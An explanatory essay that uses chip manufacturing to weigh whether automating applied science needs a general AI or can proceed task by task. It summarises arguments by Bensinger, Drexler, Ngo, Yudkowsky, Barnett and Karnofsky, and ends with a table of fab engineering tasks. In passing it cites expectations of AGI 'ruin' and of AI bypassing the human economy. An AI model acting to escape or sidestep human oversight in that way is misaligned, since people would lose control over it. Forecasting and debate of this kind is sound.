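# Does automating applied science require a general AI, or can it be done task by task? The case of chip manufacturing

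## The question, and how a chip is made

Applied science is research and engineering aimed at making something work, such as a drug or a manufacturing process, rather than at explaining nature. Much of it consists of trying settings, measuring the results, working out why something failed and choosing what to try next. Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters disagree about how machines will come to do this work. Some expect humans to keep doing most of it until somebody builds an AI that can do science as a whole. Others expect engineers to automate it one task at a time, using software that may be good only at that task. Chip manufacturing is a good test case because the engineering is very hard and AI runs on chips.

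In this debate, a task is a piece of work with an input, an output and a way to tell whether the output is good. Finding machine settings that etch a hole to a given depth is a task, but "improve the factory" is not one until somebody defines what counts as an improvement. A specialised system is software built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general model is a single AI model that people can use for many different tasks without rebuilding it. Today it is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text.

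A general model in this sense may still fall well short of the general AI that the forecasters argue about. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, Rob Bensinger allowed that the language model GPT-4 might already count as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) on some definitions. He therefore used a stricter standard, "STEM-level AGI", meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do.

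### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement "applied science will not be automated until we have general AI" can mean at least three things. The first is that no collection of specialised systems could do the work. The second is that specialised systems might be able to do the work, but in practice people will build a general AI before they have built all of them. The third is that the effects will come suddenly rather than gradually. People who make this third claim often talk of a threshold, which is a level of AI ability, or a share of tasks automated, at which total output changes abruptly.

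A general AI could be the first to match human scientists even if a narrow system could also do it. Bensinger suspected that somebody could "in principle" build a narrow system that matches scientists in one hard science without being able to reason about the others, but he very strongly expected general reasoners to get there first. He also expected them to overtake human scientists almost at once, which is a separate claim with its own grounds. A general AI could arrive first and then improve slowly, or improve quickly and still have to wait months for a factory to finish each batch of chips.

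Progress can also be sudden without a general AI. Suppose a result depends on ten tasks, and over twenty years engineers automate nine of them with specialised systems. Output may barely rise in that time, because the people doing the tenth task limit the pace. Once engineers automate that task too, output jumps.

The claim that automating applied science requires a general AI is a little harder to separate from the claim that a general AI will do it first. If specialised systems can never do the work, then a general AI would be the first to automate it, if anyone builds one. But the necessity claim could be true even if nobody ever does. Humans would then keep doing applied science, with no first system to automate it and no sudden change.

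If a specialised system does one engineering task better than an engineer, that is evidence that the task does not require a general AI. It is much weaker evidence about which kind of system will be first to do the remaining tasks, and almost no evidence about whether output will rise sharply.

There are two main answers to this question. Bensinger thinks general reasoners will come before narrow systems that can do the whole of a science. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), instead described AI as a range of services that perform tasks and could automate human work step by step and, in the end, thoroughly.

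Forecasters care about the difference mainly because it determines how much warning there is. If engineers hand over their work to AI piece by piece and output rises with each piece, outsiders can see the change in development times, factory output and hiring, and governments have years to react. If little changes until AI reaches a threshold, the same indicators may barely move before the jump.

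The stakes are higher for chips because they could create a loop in which better AI helps make more and better chips, which people then use to run more AI. Engineers at Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, remarked in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki et al., 2023) that automating their profession could evoke scenarios of a "singularity" in which AI learns to build more of itself. Part of this loop already exists, as demand for AI is leading chipmakers to expand production. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC planned to start ramping up to mass production at five factories for its newest chips in 2026, its most aggressive expansion so far, largely to meet demand from AI and high-performance computing.

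### One wafer, from blank disc to tested chips

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying up to billions of transistors, which are electronic switches, and the wiring between them. Chips are made in factories called fabs. A fab makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin polished disc that a supplier slices from a bar of very pure silicon. The usual wafer is 300 millimetres across. According to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), it holds from a few dozen to several thousand chips, depending on their size.

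The first step is deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a very thin film of material, such as a metal to carry current or an insulator to keep two wires apart. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* compares putting a film one micrometre thick on a 200-millimetre wafer to spreading an even layer of sand, one millimetre deep, over a schoolyard 200 metres wide.

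Next the fab has to shape the film. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Then, in lithography, another machine uses light to project a pattern onto the resist from a mask (also "photomask" or "reticle"), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the pattern before it reaches the wafer. With the most common kind of resist, the lit areas become soluble and a developing fluid washes them away, leaving the film bare there and covered elsewhere.

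Etching then removes the bare parts. Wet etching uses a chemical bath, while dry etching uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas whose particles react with the exposed material and carry it off. The etch has to stop at exactly the right depth, since finished layers may lie just underneath. At some layers another machine shoots ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which gives transistors their electrical properties. After that the fab strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer, and often heats it or polishes it flat.

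Engineers perform metrology and inspection between these operations. Metrology means measuring the width of lines, the thickness of films, and how well each new layer lines up with the one below. Inspection means looking for particles and malformed shapes. These steps add nothing to the chip, but catching a fault at the tenth layer saves engineers from processing dozens more layers on a ruined wafer.

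The wafer then goes through the loop again, with another film and another mask. The order and number of operations vary from layer to layer. Published step counts also vary, presumably because the writers are counting different things. Kanarik and colleagues describe hundreds of specialised steps, nearly half of which use plasma. Falan Yinug, in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, an article for the US Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a figure of up to 1,400 for the wafer alone, and Li writes of thousands for the entire process.

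When the last layer is done, fine probes touch the contacts of every chip on the wafer and test it electrically. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A diamond saw cuts the wafer up, the good chips go into protective packages with outside connections, and the packaged chips go through a final round of tests at different voltages and temperatures.

Even rare errors at each step can greatly reduce a fab's yield. If a process has 1,000 steps and each independently spoils one chip in a thousand, the yield is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If each step spoils only one chip in ten thousand, the yield is about 90 per cent. Real failures are not independent (a bad film at one layer may do no harm until a later etch), but the calculation explains why engineers will spend weeks on a step that already looks nearly perfect.

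Each step has a recipe, which is the set of settings or rules the tool follows. For a plasma etch, the settings include the pressure, the electrical powers, the flows of the reactive gases and the wafer temperature. There may be many trillions of possible combinations. Kanarik and colleagues report that engineers typically try about a hundred, because each trial costs more than a thousand dollars in wafer, machine time and electron microscopy.

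A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with its own transistor shape, materials, sequence of steps and recipes. Node names such as "7 nm" and "2 nm" are labels and do not reflect real dimensions in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), as heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* points out. Yield generally starts low at a new node and rises as engineers find and remove the causes of failure. TSMC's 2 nm node went into mass production in the last quarter of 2025 with a new, more complicated transistor, and the company says yield has improved faster than it did at the previous node, 3 nm.

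### Why a run takes months

Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through the fab. According to Yinug's 2021 figures, it averages about 12 weeks and runs to 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, with up to six more for packaging and final test. Fabs often measure it in days per mask layer. *Battling fab cycle times* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2017) gives 1 to 1.5 days per layer for an average fab and 0.8 for the best. Chips at the 28 nm node had 40 to 50 layers, and the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm.

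Most of this time is waiting. Wafers travel in lots of 25, and no wafer can leave a machine until the whole lot is through, so a lithography step of one minute per wafer may hold the lot for 45 minutes. Then the lot queues for the next machine. A fab could shorten the queues by running half empty, but the machines are so expensive that owners want them busy. Queues grow steeply as machines approach full use. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive and finish at random, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average processing time, where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. The wait equals the processing time at 50 per cent use, and is four times as long at 80 per cent and nine times as long at 90 per cent. Fabs manage their queues better than this model assumes, but when demand is high they typically run above 80 per cent of capacity.

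The Japanese start-up Rapidus aims to avoid much of the delay by processing every wafer singly instead of in batches. Van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, reports a target cycle time of 50 days, compared with a typical 120, and 15 days for urgent orders. The company set these targets before it had begun mass production. If it meets them, physical and chemical processes that can't be sped up account for only a small part of today's four months.

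The long cycle time delays feedback for engineers. An engineer who changes an etching recipe can examine a test wafer under a microscope fairly soon, but may need months to learn whether the change lowered the yield or caused damage that shows up only forty layers later.

### Who decides what

Fabs are highly automated. Overhead vehicles carry the wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software selects which lot goes next. The work left to engineers is mostly judgement, and TSMC's job advertisements show reasonably well how one large manufacturer divides this work.

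Process engineers, or module engineers, are each responsible for one kind of step, such as etching, lithography or thin films. Their main decision is the recipe for that step. In development work, TSMC also expects them to investigate new materials, develop new machines with suppliers, deal with failures in the new process, and write the operating procedures for its mass production. On a running line, the job is more conservative and is largely to keep a working step from drifting.

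Equipment engineers maintain the machines, diagnose faults and repair them. In practice, they also judge whether a tool is fit to run. TSMC says that less downtime means lower production costs.

Yield engineers track defects and the share of chips that work, and try to find the cause of the losses. According to TSMC (2026), they use measuring tools to find possible problems and work with the process team to solve them. They also choose and set up the inspection equipment, which determines which defects the fab can detect.

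Integration engineers are responsible for the whole sequence. They find out what a customer needs from a chip, take that back to the engineering groups, and decide whether a change that helps one step is acceptable for the others. Their work overlaps with that of the yield engineers. In *Module Integration Engineer*, a 2024 advertisement for its Arizona fab, TSMC recruits for both departments under one title.

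Suppose chips near the edge of the wafer begin to fail. A yield engineer traces the failures to residue at the bottom of certain holes. The process engineer proposes a longer etch to clear it. The integration engineer objects that this will thin the layer underneath, which another step relies on. Meanwhile, the equipment engineer notices that all the bad wafers went through the same etching chamber, and finds a worn part. Several of the tasks here have clear inputs and outputs, but some of the work, such as deciding whose explanation to pursue first, is harder to write down as a task.

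### Making chips and designing them

Separate designers, often at another company, decide what the chip computes. TSMC makes only its customers' products, and in 2024 it made over 11,000 of them for more than 500 customers. The designers work out the circuit in software and deliver it as a file. A mask shop translates the file into instructions for a machine that writes the patterns onto masks with electron beams, and the masks go to the fab. Ishimaru, presenting Rapidus's case for faster production, said the path from concept to shipped product takes about three years, including nearly six months to make the wafer.

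In chip manufacturing, the applied science is the work of getting a given pattern onto silicon reliably and cheaply. Light blurs and distorts very small patterns, so engineers deform the shapes on the mask to make the pattern print correctly. This can look like design, but it is part of manufacturing because it changes the drawing without changing the circuit.

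## Must a general scientific reasoner come first? The arguments on both sides

Bensinger wanted to explain why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster. Drexler thought that people who worry about such disasters had the wrong picture of advanced AI, because they imagined one powerful mind with goals of its own. Neither was writing about chip factories, but both needed an account of how machines will come to do science, and they disagree about whether a general scientific reasoner must come first.

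### Bensinger's argument for generality

In his MIRI essay, Bensinger starts from the fact that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected them for either. His follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, gives examples of the problems that evolution did select brains to solve, such as not eating poisonous berries and winning over powerful coalitions. Brains that could solve those problems turned out to be capable of every science. Bensinger uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever in the brain made this possible. He means the capacity to reason about a field, not knowledge of it, so an AI could have general intelligence and still be bad at physics, like many clever people who never learned any.

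Bensinger then contrasts this with AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. He calls it a very impressive reasoner, but it considers only sequences of board positions. A scientist has to consider sequences of states of the physical world, which he thinks raises problems of a different kind. A program can represent a Go position completely, but nobody can simulate the physical world in full detail. A scientific reasoner therefore has to work at several levels of detail and choose which level, and which parts of the world, to think about. It also has to spend nearly all its effort on the tiny subset of questions relevant to the problem. AlphaGo can perhaps do this with rules of thumb that work only for Go, but a system that faces many kinds of problem needs more general ones.

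Fault-finding in a fab is a fair example of what he means. An engineer investigating a bad etch may think of the chamber as a set of adjustable controls, a reacting gas, or a machine with parts that wear out, and much of the skill is in knowing which of these views to try.

Bensinger's argument depends mostly on his expectation that people will automate two abilities only once they have STEM-level AGI, if ever. One is performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. The other is matching smart humans in one hard science "across all the scientific work humans do in that field". He expects people to find general reasoners before narrow systems that can do these things, for the same basic reason that general intelligence evolved so early in the history of human technology.

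Finally, he thinks having all the sciences at once is worth much more than the sum of their separate values. Sciences help one another, and a reasoner who has them all can found new fields and use one insight to reach dozens of others that depend on it.

Bensinger also argues, on separate grounds, that such an AI would soon surpass human scientists. He notes that Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year. He adds that human working memory is tiny, and that engineers can give software more hardware but cannot do the same for a brain. None of this is relevant to whether specialised systems will do most of a fab's engineering first.

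Because his standard for a science includes the word "all", his claim covers the whole of the work, including the last part. A fab that gave nine-tenths of its etching work to narrow software and left the unusual cases to its engineers would not contradict him.

### Does the human case carry over to machines?

The human example shows that a system can become able to do science without any training in science. Before language models, this was the main reason to believe such transfer was possible.

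Evolution is much weaker evidence about whether general or narrow scientists are easier to make. To learn that from evolution, we would need a case in which it favoured science, so that we could see which kind appeared first, but it never favoured science in either form. It did favour particular skills, and in those cases it mostly produced narrow abilities. Echolocation evolved several times, in bats and whales among others, while a species that does physics evolved once.

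Animals and engineers also face different circumstances. An animal has one brain to handle whatever problems arise, and it can't get a second one for a new kind of problem. An engineer automating an etching step can choose the problem, fix a target, collect measurements and ignore everything else, and under those conditions a narrow system needs few resources.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised another doubt in a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, in late 2021. Ngo had once found the argument that AI would improve abruptly because humans had fairly compelling, but he became less convinced after looking at the details. He thought that the human leap came partly from a sharp cultural shift, when people began to accumulate knowledge across generations, and that AI training would contain nothing similar. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages that brains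 lacked, since developers can run more and more of it. Both points seem right, and together they make the human precedent a poor guide to timing in either direction.

Bensinger's argument would be stronger if it relied on the long tail of rare tasks in every science instead of on evolution. A company will pay for software that tunes a common type of etch because it will use the software thousands of times, but it won't pay a team to build a system for a fault that occurs once. There may also be no data to build that system from. If such tasks make up a large part of engineering, a general reasoner could be the cheapest way to finish automating it, even though narrow systems are the cheapest way to begin. How much of a fab's work consists of such tasks is an empirical question that can't be settled from the history of the human brain.

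The claim that the sciences are more valuable together is plausible, and chip manufacturing is good evidence for it, since every layer of a chip depends on optics, chemistry and plasma physics. But no engineer in a fab has mastered all of these fields. Specialists combine their knowledge through meetings, specifications and test wafers. So the sciences must be connected somehow to produce the extra value, but no single mind has to know them all.

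### Thresholds, and the people who fill the gaps

Yudkowsky suggested to Ngo that systems often have threshold functions inside them as well as smooth ones, and that people imagine one smooth curve of progress only because they don't know the details. Photoresist has roughly this kind of threshold. The light falling on it varies gradually from place to place, but the resist switches fairly sharply from staying in place to washing away, which gives the printed lines clean edges. In human history the threshold was communication or culture, or something like them. Yudkowsky expected the history of AI to be complicated too, with odd thresholds of its own.

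Ngo replied that the impact of AI should not have too many thresholds, because at every point humans will fill in for whatever the AI can't do. Culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had nobody to fill in for them. If another intelligent species had been around to teach them, they would have developed more gradually.

This is a good reply, and it describes a fab well. Software that can tune a recipe but can't decide which fault to pursue is useful straight away, because an engineer can make that decision. But the work can then go only as fast as the engineer, just as the people doing the last of the ten tasks limited the speed in the earlier example. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger against early jumps than against a late one.

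Yudkowsky largely agreed with Ngo about the next few years but disagreed about what would follow. He said that something like Ngo's point explains why he expects AI to have little effect on gross domestic product until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. Before then, he expects industries that are "mostly human plus one thing", whose owners take their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

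Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about how far AI can get in science without general intelligence. Yudkowsky held that science consists of some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that a scientist needs all of them. His examples of deep steps were discarding the assumptions behind one's earlier questions and inventing new ways to represent a problem. Ngo replied that even someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence has general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. If AI without general intelligence could outdo that person at research but not match the best scientists, Ngo argued, its limit would have to fall in the small gap between two very similar brains, which would be a strange coincidence. Yudkowsky answered that the limit probably lies below the tenth-percentile person.

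That answer no longer holds up well, at least in its simple form. Current language models are far better than such a person at almost any scientific task that can be done in writing. Either they have general intelligence as Yudkowsky understands it, or AI can get further without it than he thought. He had allowed for both possibilities. He said that if an AI did learn to solve hard scientific problems, its developers had probably trained it past the point where its thinking was safely shallow. He also said he could imagine, though it would surprise him, an AI that was a skilled scientist but thought ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

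Nobody can measure in advance whether a task is "deep" or "shallow". Machines mastered Go while still failing in the last 0.1 per cent of driving conditions, although many people had thought that Go needed deep thought and driving did not. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, and noted that machines had not yet mastered it. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this could mean either that mathematics was shallow or that the models are capable of deep thought. Until somebody finds an independent test of depth, calling a fab task deep adds little to saying that AI can't do it yet.

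Yudkowsky had a more concrete argument about data, which applies directly to chips. He and Ngo agreed that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could do only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because it can't come up with new abstract concepts. Ngo still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. If there were too few simulations to train one on, for example, they might train another to help with that. Yudkowsky objected that the second system would have the same problem. If real tests are expensive, simulation is impossible and there are too few samples to train the first system, there are also too few to train one that generates samples.

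Etching fits the description fairly well, yet human engineers manage with about a hundred expensive trials. They make up for the shortage of data with physics, experience of other machines and a sense of what usually goes wrong. A machine needs some substitute for this background, which a narrow system trained only on the wafers it processes lacks. This seems a stronger reason than the argument from evolution to expect general models to matter in a fab. It is not decisive, because engineers can also build background knowledge into a narrow system by hand, for instance as equations or limits on the search.

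Applied science may also need fewer deep steps than Yudkowsky supposed. When Ngo suggested that people could build early engines without much deep theory, Yudkowsky replied that steam engines did not work until the mathematics of heat existed. Ngo did not dispute this, but the history supports him. Thomas Newcomen's engines, developed by tinkering, were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the founding work on the theory of heat engines in 1824. Theory later made the engines much better.

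Steven Byrnes holds a more extreme threshold view. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects a future kind of AI, different from language models, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says this belief is unusual. If he is right, we can't predict what is coming from the progress of today's AI in fabs, because the important system will not descend from the ones in use. For the same reason, today's results from fabs can't be evidence for or against his view.

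### Drexler's argument for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler starts from how organisations do research and development, which he describes as a process whose component tasks people can inspect, rearrange and automate a few at a time. In AI research, for example, some people design training algorithms, others build benchmarks and others design chips. These tasks depend only loosely on one another, and none requires competence at everything.

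Drexler then treats each task as a potential service, which delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His favourite example is translation. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only turn one text into another, and if its developers optimised it well, it would spend no effort on anything else. He therefore distinguishes what a system knows from what it does, and requires only the second to be narrow.

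Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, which doesn't have to happen inside a single system. One group of services can develop, test and upgrade others. If they can do this for any task a customer requests, the collection as a whole is general even though no single service is. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. He pictures the possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A gap between tiles represents tasks for which nobody has built a service yet. A service that builds other services covers a very large area but takes longer to respond.

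Drexler thinks this arrangement is both possible and natural. Bodies of specialised knowledge mostly don't depend on one another, so people learn organic chemistry and financial management separately, and he sees similar advantages for machines. In his account of engineering design, one system talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into a formal specification, and a third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, drawing on a library of earlier work. Human designers already divide the work in much this way. In his view, giving all of it to one general agent doesn't make it simpler: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away."

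Drexler made the same argument about medicine. Developing a single treatment requires many separate skills, and he found it hard to imagine developers treating all biomedical research, or even all cancer research, as one task for a generic system to learn.

Drexler's case for complete automation is weaker than his case for partial automation. He reasons that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, and that these include the AI research tasks people still do. The conclusion follows, but he states the premise that all human tasks can be automated this way as a hypothesis and does not defend it. Someone who agrees with Bensinger could accept the premise and add that automating some of those tasks will require a general reasoner. Drexler also admits that people still had to define the space in which automated methods search, and he expected new search spaces, fundamental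 innovations and the construction of tasks to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

He claimed that by the time anyone built a general agent, comparable abilities would already be available as services. He still thought it likely that somebody would build one, unless others prevented it, because so many people want to.

### Who divides the work?

Ngo discussed the report with Drexler at length before replying to it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. His objections were about what happens when the services have to work together.

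He argued that many complex tasks can't be divided cleanly. While writing his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding among several services, or how one service could pass it to another that did the writing. A yield engineer with six weeks of ambiguous evidence about a fault has much the same problem. She can send a colleague her data more easily than her sense of which explanations are still plausible.

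Ngo claimed that people are bad at choosing the parts of an advanced AI, not that it would have none. A system trained end to end, which learns its own internal divisions, tends to outperform one whose parts and connections developers specified by hand. One of Drexler's own examples supports Ngo. It is a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, in which a managing component learned which experts to consult and the experts came to specialise in different aspects of language. The example shows that division of labour is useful, but the system learned that division during training instead of having engineers decide what each expert was for.

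Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system, and better still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Such a system would closely resemble the general AI that Drexler thought unnecessary.

Ngo's last objection of this kind was about coordination. Something has to combine the services for each new task, and this seems to require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator from bounded services too, and thought the real disagreement would then be about how well it competes with a unified one.

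Engineers have spent decades breaking chip manufacturing into steps, with a target for each step and a measurement to check it. Software can use all of this without being able to invent it. So for a fab that is already running, it is mostly wrong to object that dividing the work takes a general intelligence, and that Drexler has only moved that intelligence from the workers to the manager. The existing division didn't come from a single mind either. Chipmakers, equipment suppliers and chemical companies each settled their own part, and probably nobody has ever understood the whole in detail.

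The objection is stronger when the process changes. A new type of transistor adds steps and changes how existing ones interact, so a target that was adequate for one node may be wrong for the next. Somebody has to notice this and redraw the boundaries between tasks. Dividing this job among more services only helps if something assigns work to them. At the top level, a fixed rule can do this in familiar situations, but unfamiliar ones require a person or a machine with broad understanding.

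In practice, a person can keep redrawing the boundaries between tasks for a long time, because this is a small share of the total work. Specialised systems could then do most of a fab's engineering without a general AI. Drexler left open whether they could do all of it, and Ngo gave good reasons to doubt that they could.

### One model, many tasks

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. When he reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its abstract model still fitted well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a task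 with extra training or just instructions. But he conceded that language models had significantly weakened, though not refuted, his argument that a single general system would be more complex to build. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

Matthew Barnett thought the change was bigger than that. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written about four years after the report, he says the report had led him to picture developers training a new model from scratch for each task, beginning with the cheapest, and automation spreading slowly through the economy. Training from scratch each time becomes very wasteful once training is expensive. It makes more sense to train one large "foundation model" on general data and then adapt it.

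He illustrates the consequence with invented numbers. Suppose automating each task separately costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable task, then save up for the next. Now suppose creating general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs only $1 billion, so ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. The world would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

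Whether automation arrives all at once depends on how the cost divides between building general intelligence and adapting it to each task. If general intelligence cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, and companies would still work through them one by one. In a fab, much of the cost of adaptation may be physical, because somebody has to run test wafers, connect the software to machines and convince the owners that it won't ruin a month's production. A better model may reduce the number of test wafers needed, but not the cost of each one. Barnett also allows that generality comes in degrees, since each GPT model was more general than the one before. He guessed that developers would need between 100,000 and 10 billion times more training computation to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost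 everything. How sudden that transition looks depends on how fast they can add computation.

He still expected specialised systems to exist, but for a different reason from Drexler's. A general model costs more to run than a specialised one, so after adapting it to a task, a company will want to shrink it as far as possible. This could produce a small translation model, but probably not a small model that does the job of a chief executive.

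A general model that people use one task at a time therefore fits neither of the original pictures very well. In use, it resembles Drexler's services, because an engineer gives it a defined job and a budget and checks the result. But developers trained it once, and it became useful for many jobs they had not specifically planned for, much as Bensinger says of the human brain. If such a model takes over recipe tuning in a fab, Drexler and Bensinger can both fairly claim support for their views, since a service did the work and generality came first. For getting some warning, it is more useful to know whether the same model can take over the next task with little extra work.

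### How much automation would be enough?

Both sides tend to talk as if the aim were to automate all of science. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered what happens if AI falls slightly short. He had written a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, which described what would follow if AI automated everything needed for scientific and technological progress. *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses what he thought was the weakest point in the series, which is that an AI that automated only 99 per cent of this work might have far less effect. It might propose experiments but not be able to run them, or run them but not be able to get regulatory clearance, and the remaining one per cent would then hold everything up. Even an AI with no such gaps might have to wait for the results of real experiments.

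Karnofsky accepted all this as roughly right but replied that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because these could supply one another with computing power, energy and materials and so grow explosively.

Computers are first on his list, so the reply applies directly to chip manufacturing. It requires fewer activities to be automated, but each still has to be automated almost completely, and Karnofsky acknowledges that he has not spelled out how. There are also more of these activities than his list suggests, because a fab depends on suppliers of lenses, pumps, ultrapure chemicals and masks, each with its own engineers, and if any one of them stays slow, so does the fab.

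Even so, this is a problem for both of the original positions. If automating a few activities is enough, specialised systems might transform the world before anyone builds Bensinger's general reasoner, which could do all the sciences. And people who follow Drexler can't assume that gradual automation will have gradual effects.

### What each side should expect to see in a fab

None of these writers made forecasts about fabs, but their arguments imply some. All of them, including Bensinger, expect software to beat engineers at tuning a recipe. Bensinger remarks that narrow AI often goes well past human ability on the task it was designed for.

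If Bensinger is right, these successes will stay scattered. Fabs will buy good tools for particular steps, but no specialised system will cover everything that a lithography engineer does, and the remaining work will be hard to automate. Then a general reasoner will arrive, and within a short time it will automate process, equipment, yield and integration engineering, including tasks for which nobody had built a tool. In Yudkowsky's version, less changes at first, and fabs employ nearly as many engineers as before, earn somewhat more money and take about as long to develop each node.

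If Drexler is right, the list of automated tasks should grow steadily, and each new task should take less time to automate as the AI services that build other AI services improve. Etching and lithography should still have separate systems. Drexler expected people's work in AI development to shift from technical implementation to describing tasks and judging results, so process engineers' work should change similarly, starting years before they become unnecessary. Meanwhile, development times for new nodes should fall noticeably.

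If Ngo's objections are right, systems that learn across several steps at once should start to outperform collections of separate tools that pass each other numbers, and the software should be less divided by engineering department than the staff are. If Barnett is right, a fab should see little change for a while and then have a great many tasks automated within a few years, nearly all of them by smaller, adapted copies of a few foundation models.

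The most informative evidence would be how much additional work a system that has mastered etching recipes needs before it can help diagnose a yield problem, which has different data and no fixed target. If each new task takes years of development, Drexler's original picture is close to the truth. If it takes a few weeks of adaptation, the general model matters more than the division into tasks, even if engineers still use it one task at a time. It would also help to record who defines the tasks, because Ngo's point about humans filling the gaps still holds as long as people do.

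## Chip engineering divided into tasks

Fabs divide engineering by department, but software usually takes over only part of an engineer's job, so the table splits the thinking part of the work into fifteen tasks. They are ordered roughly from those that software does with little help to those that people still do. The costs are rough because fabs seldom publish theirs, and each is for one attempt at the task.

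| Task | Input | Output | How success is checked | Cost of a trial | What does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting drift | Latest measurements and settings | Setting for the next run | Distance from the target | One ordinary production run | Feedback formulas |
| Predicting measurements (virtual metrology) | Sensor readings from the machine | Estimated thickness, width or depth | Comparison with real measurements | Seconds of computing on stored data | Statistical and learned models, alongside real measurements |
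| Detecting faults | Sensor readings and alarms | A warning, or none | Faults missed and false alarms | Seconds on stored data; spoiled wafers if a real fault slips through | Limits on readings, learned detectors, some AI agents |
| Scheduling lots | Queues, due dates, state of each machine | Which lot goes next | Output, lateness, machine use | Minutes to hours in simulation; weeks on a real line | Rules tuned by experts; solvers for bottleneck machines |
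| Classifying defects | Microscope images, maps of failed chips | Type of defect | Engineers' labels | Seconds per image | Image classifiers, with engineers reviewing |
| Choosing what to measure | Past results, capacity of the measuring tools | A sampling plan | Faults missed, time spent measuring | Weeks of production | Rules that engineers set |
| Matching tools | Sensor logs from similar machines | Which machine differs, and how | Equal results on every machine | Seconds on logs; test wafers to confirm | Statistical software and equipment engineers |
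| Planning maintenance | Wear, sensor trends, production plan | Date and extent of the service | Breakdowns and hours lost | Weeks to months | Fixed intervals, predictive software, engineers' judgement |
| Correcting masks | Circuit pattern, model of the optics | Altered mask shapes | Simulated print, then a real one | Hours of computing; a new mask and test wafers to confirm | Specialised software that engineers maintain |
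| Tuning a recipe | Target, machine limits, earlier trials | Machine settings | Measured result against the target | Over $1,000 | Process engineers, some with optimisation software |
| Finding root causes | Defects, wafer histories, sensor logs | An explanation and a remedy | Whether the losses stop | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Yield engineers with analysis software; AI agents on trial |
| Approving a change | Test results, needs of later steps | Yes, no, or more tests | Later yield and reliability | Weeks to months | Integration engineers |
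| Ordering the process steps | Transistor design, available steps | The full sequence | Working chips at a good yield | Months for a full run | Integration engineers, with simulation |
| Choosing materials | Required properties, suppliers' data | A material and a way to apply it | Electrical tests, contamination, lifetime | Days for a test film; months for a chip | Process engineers and suppliers, with simulation |
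| Deciding what the next process should achieve | Customers' needs, costs, rivals' plans | Targets for speed, power, density and date | Sales | Years | Managers, senior engineers and customers |

### Correcting drift with a formula

Machines in a fab change as they run. During deposition some of the material lands on the chamber walls, and etching baths lose strength, so a recipe that was right last week may be slightly wrong today. Run-to-run control corrects for this by adjusting the recipe between runs (a run may be a single wafer or a whole lot). *A survey of run-to-run control for batch processes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces the method to Sachs and his co-workers in the early 1990s. Before that, manufacturing staff had to work out for themselves how machine settings related to results.

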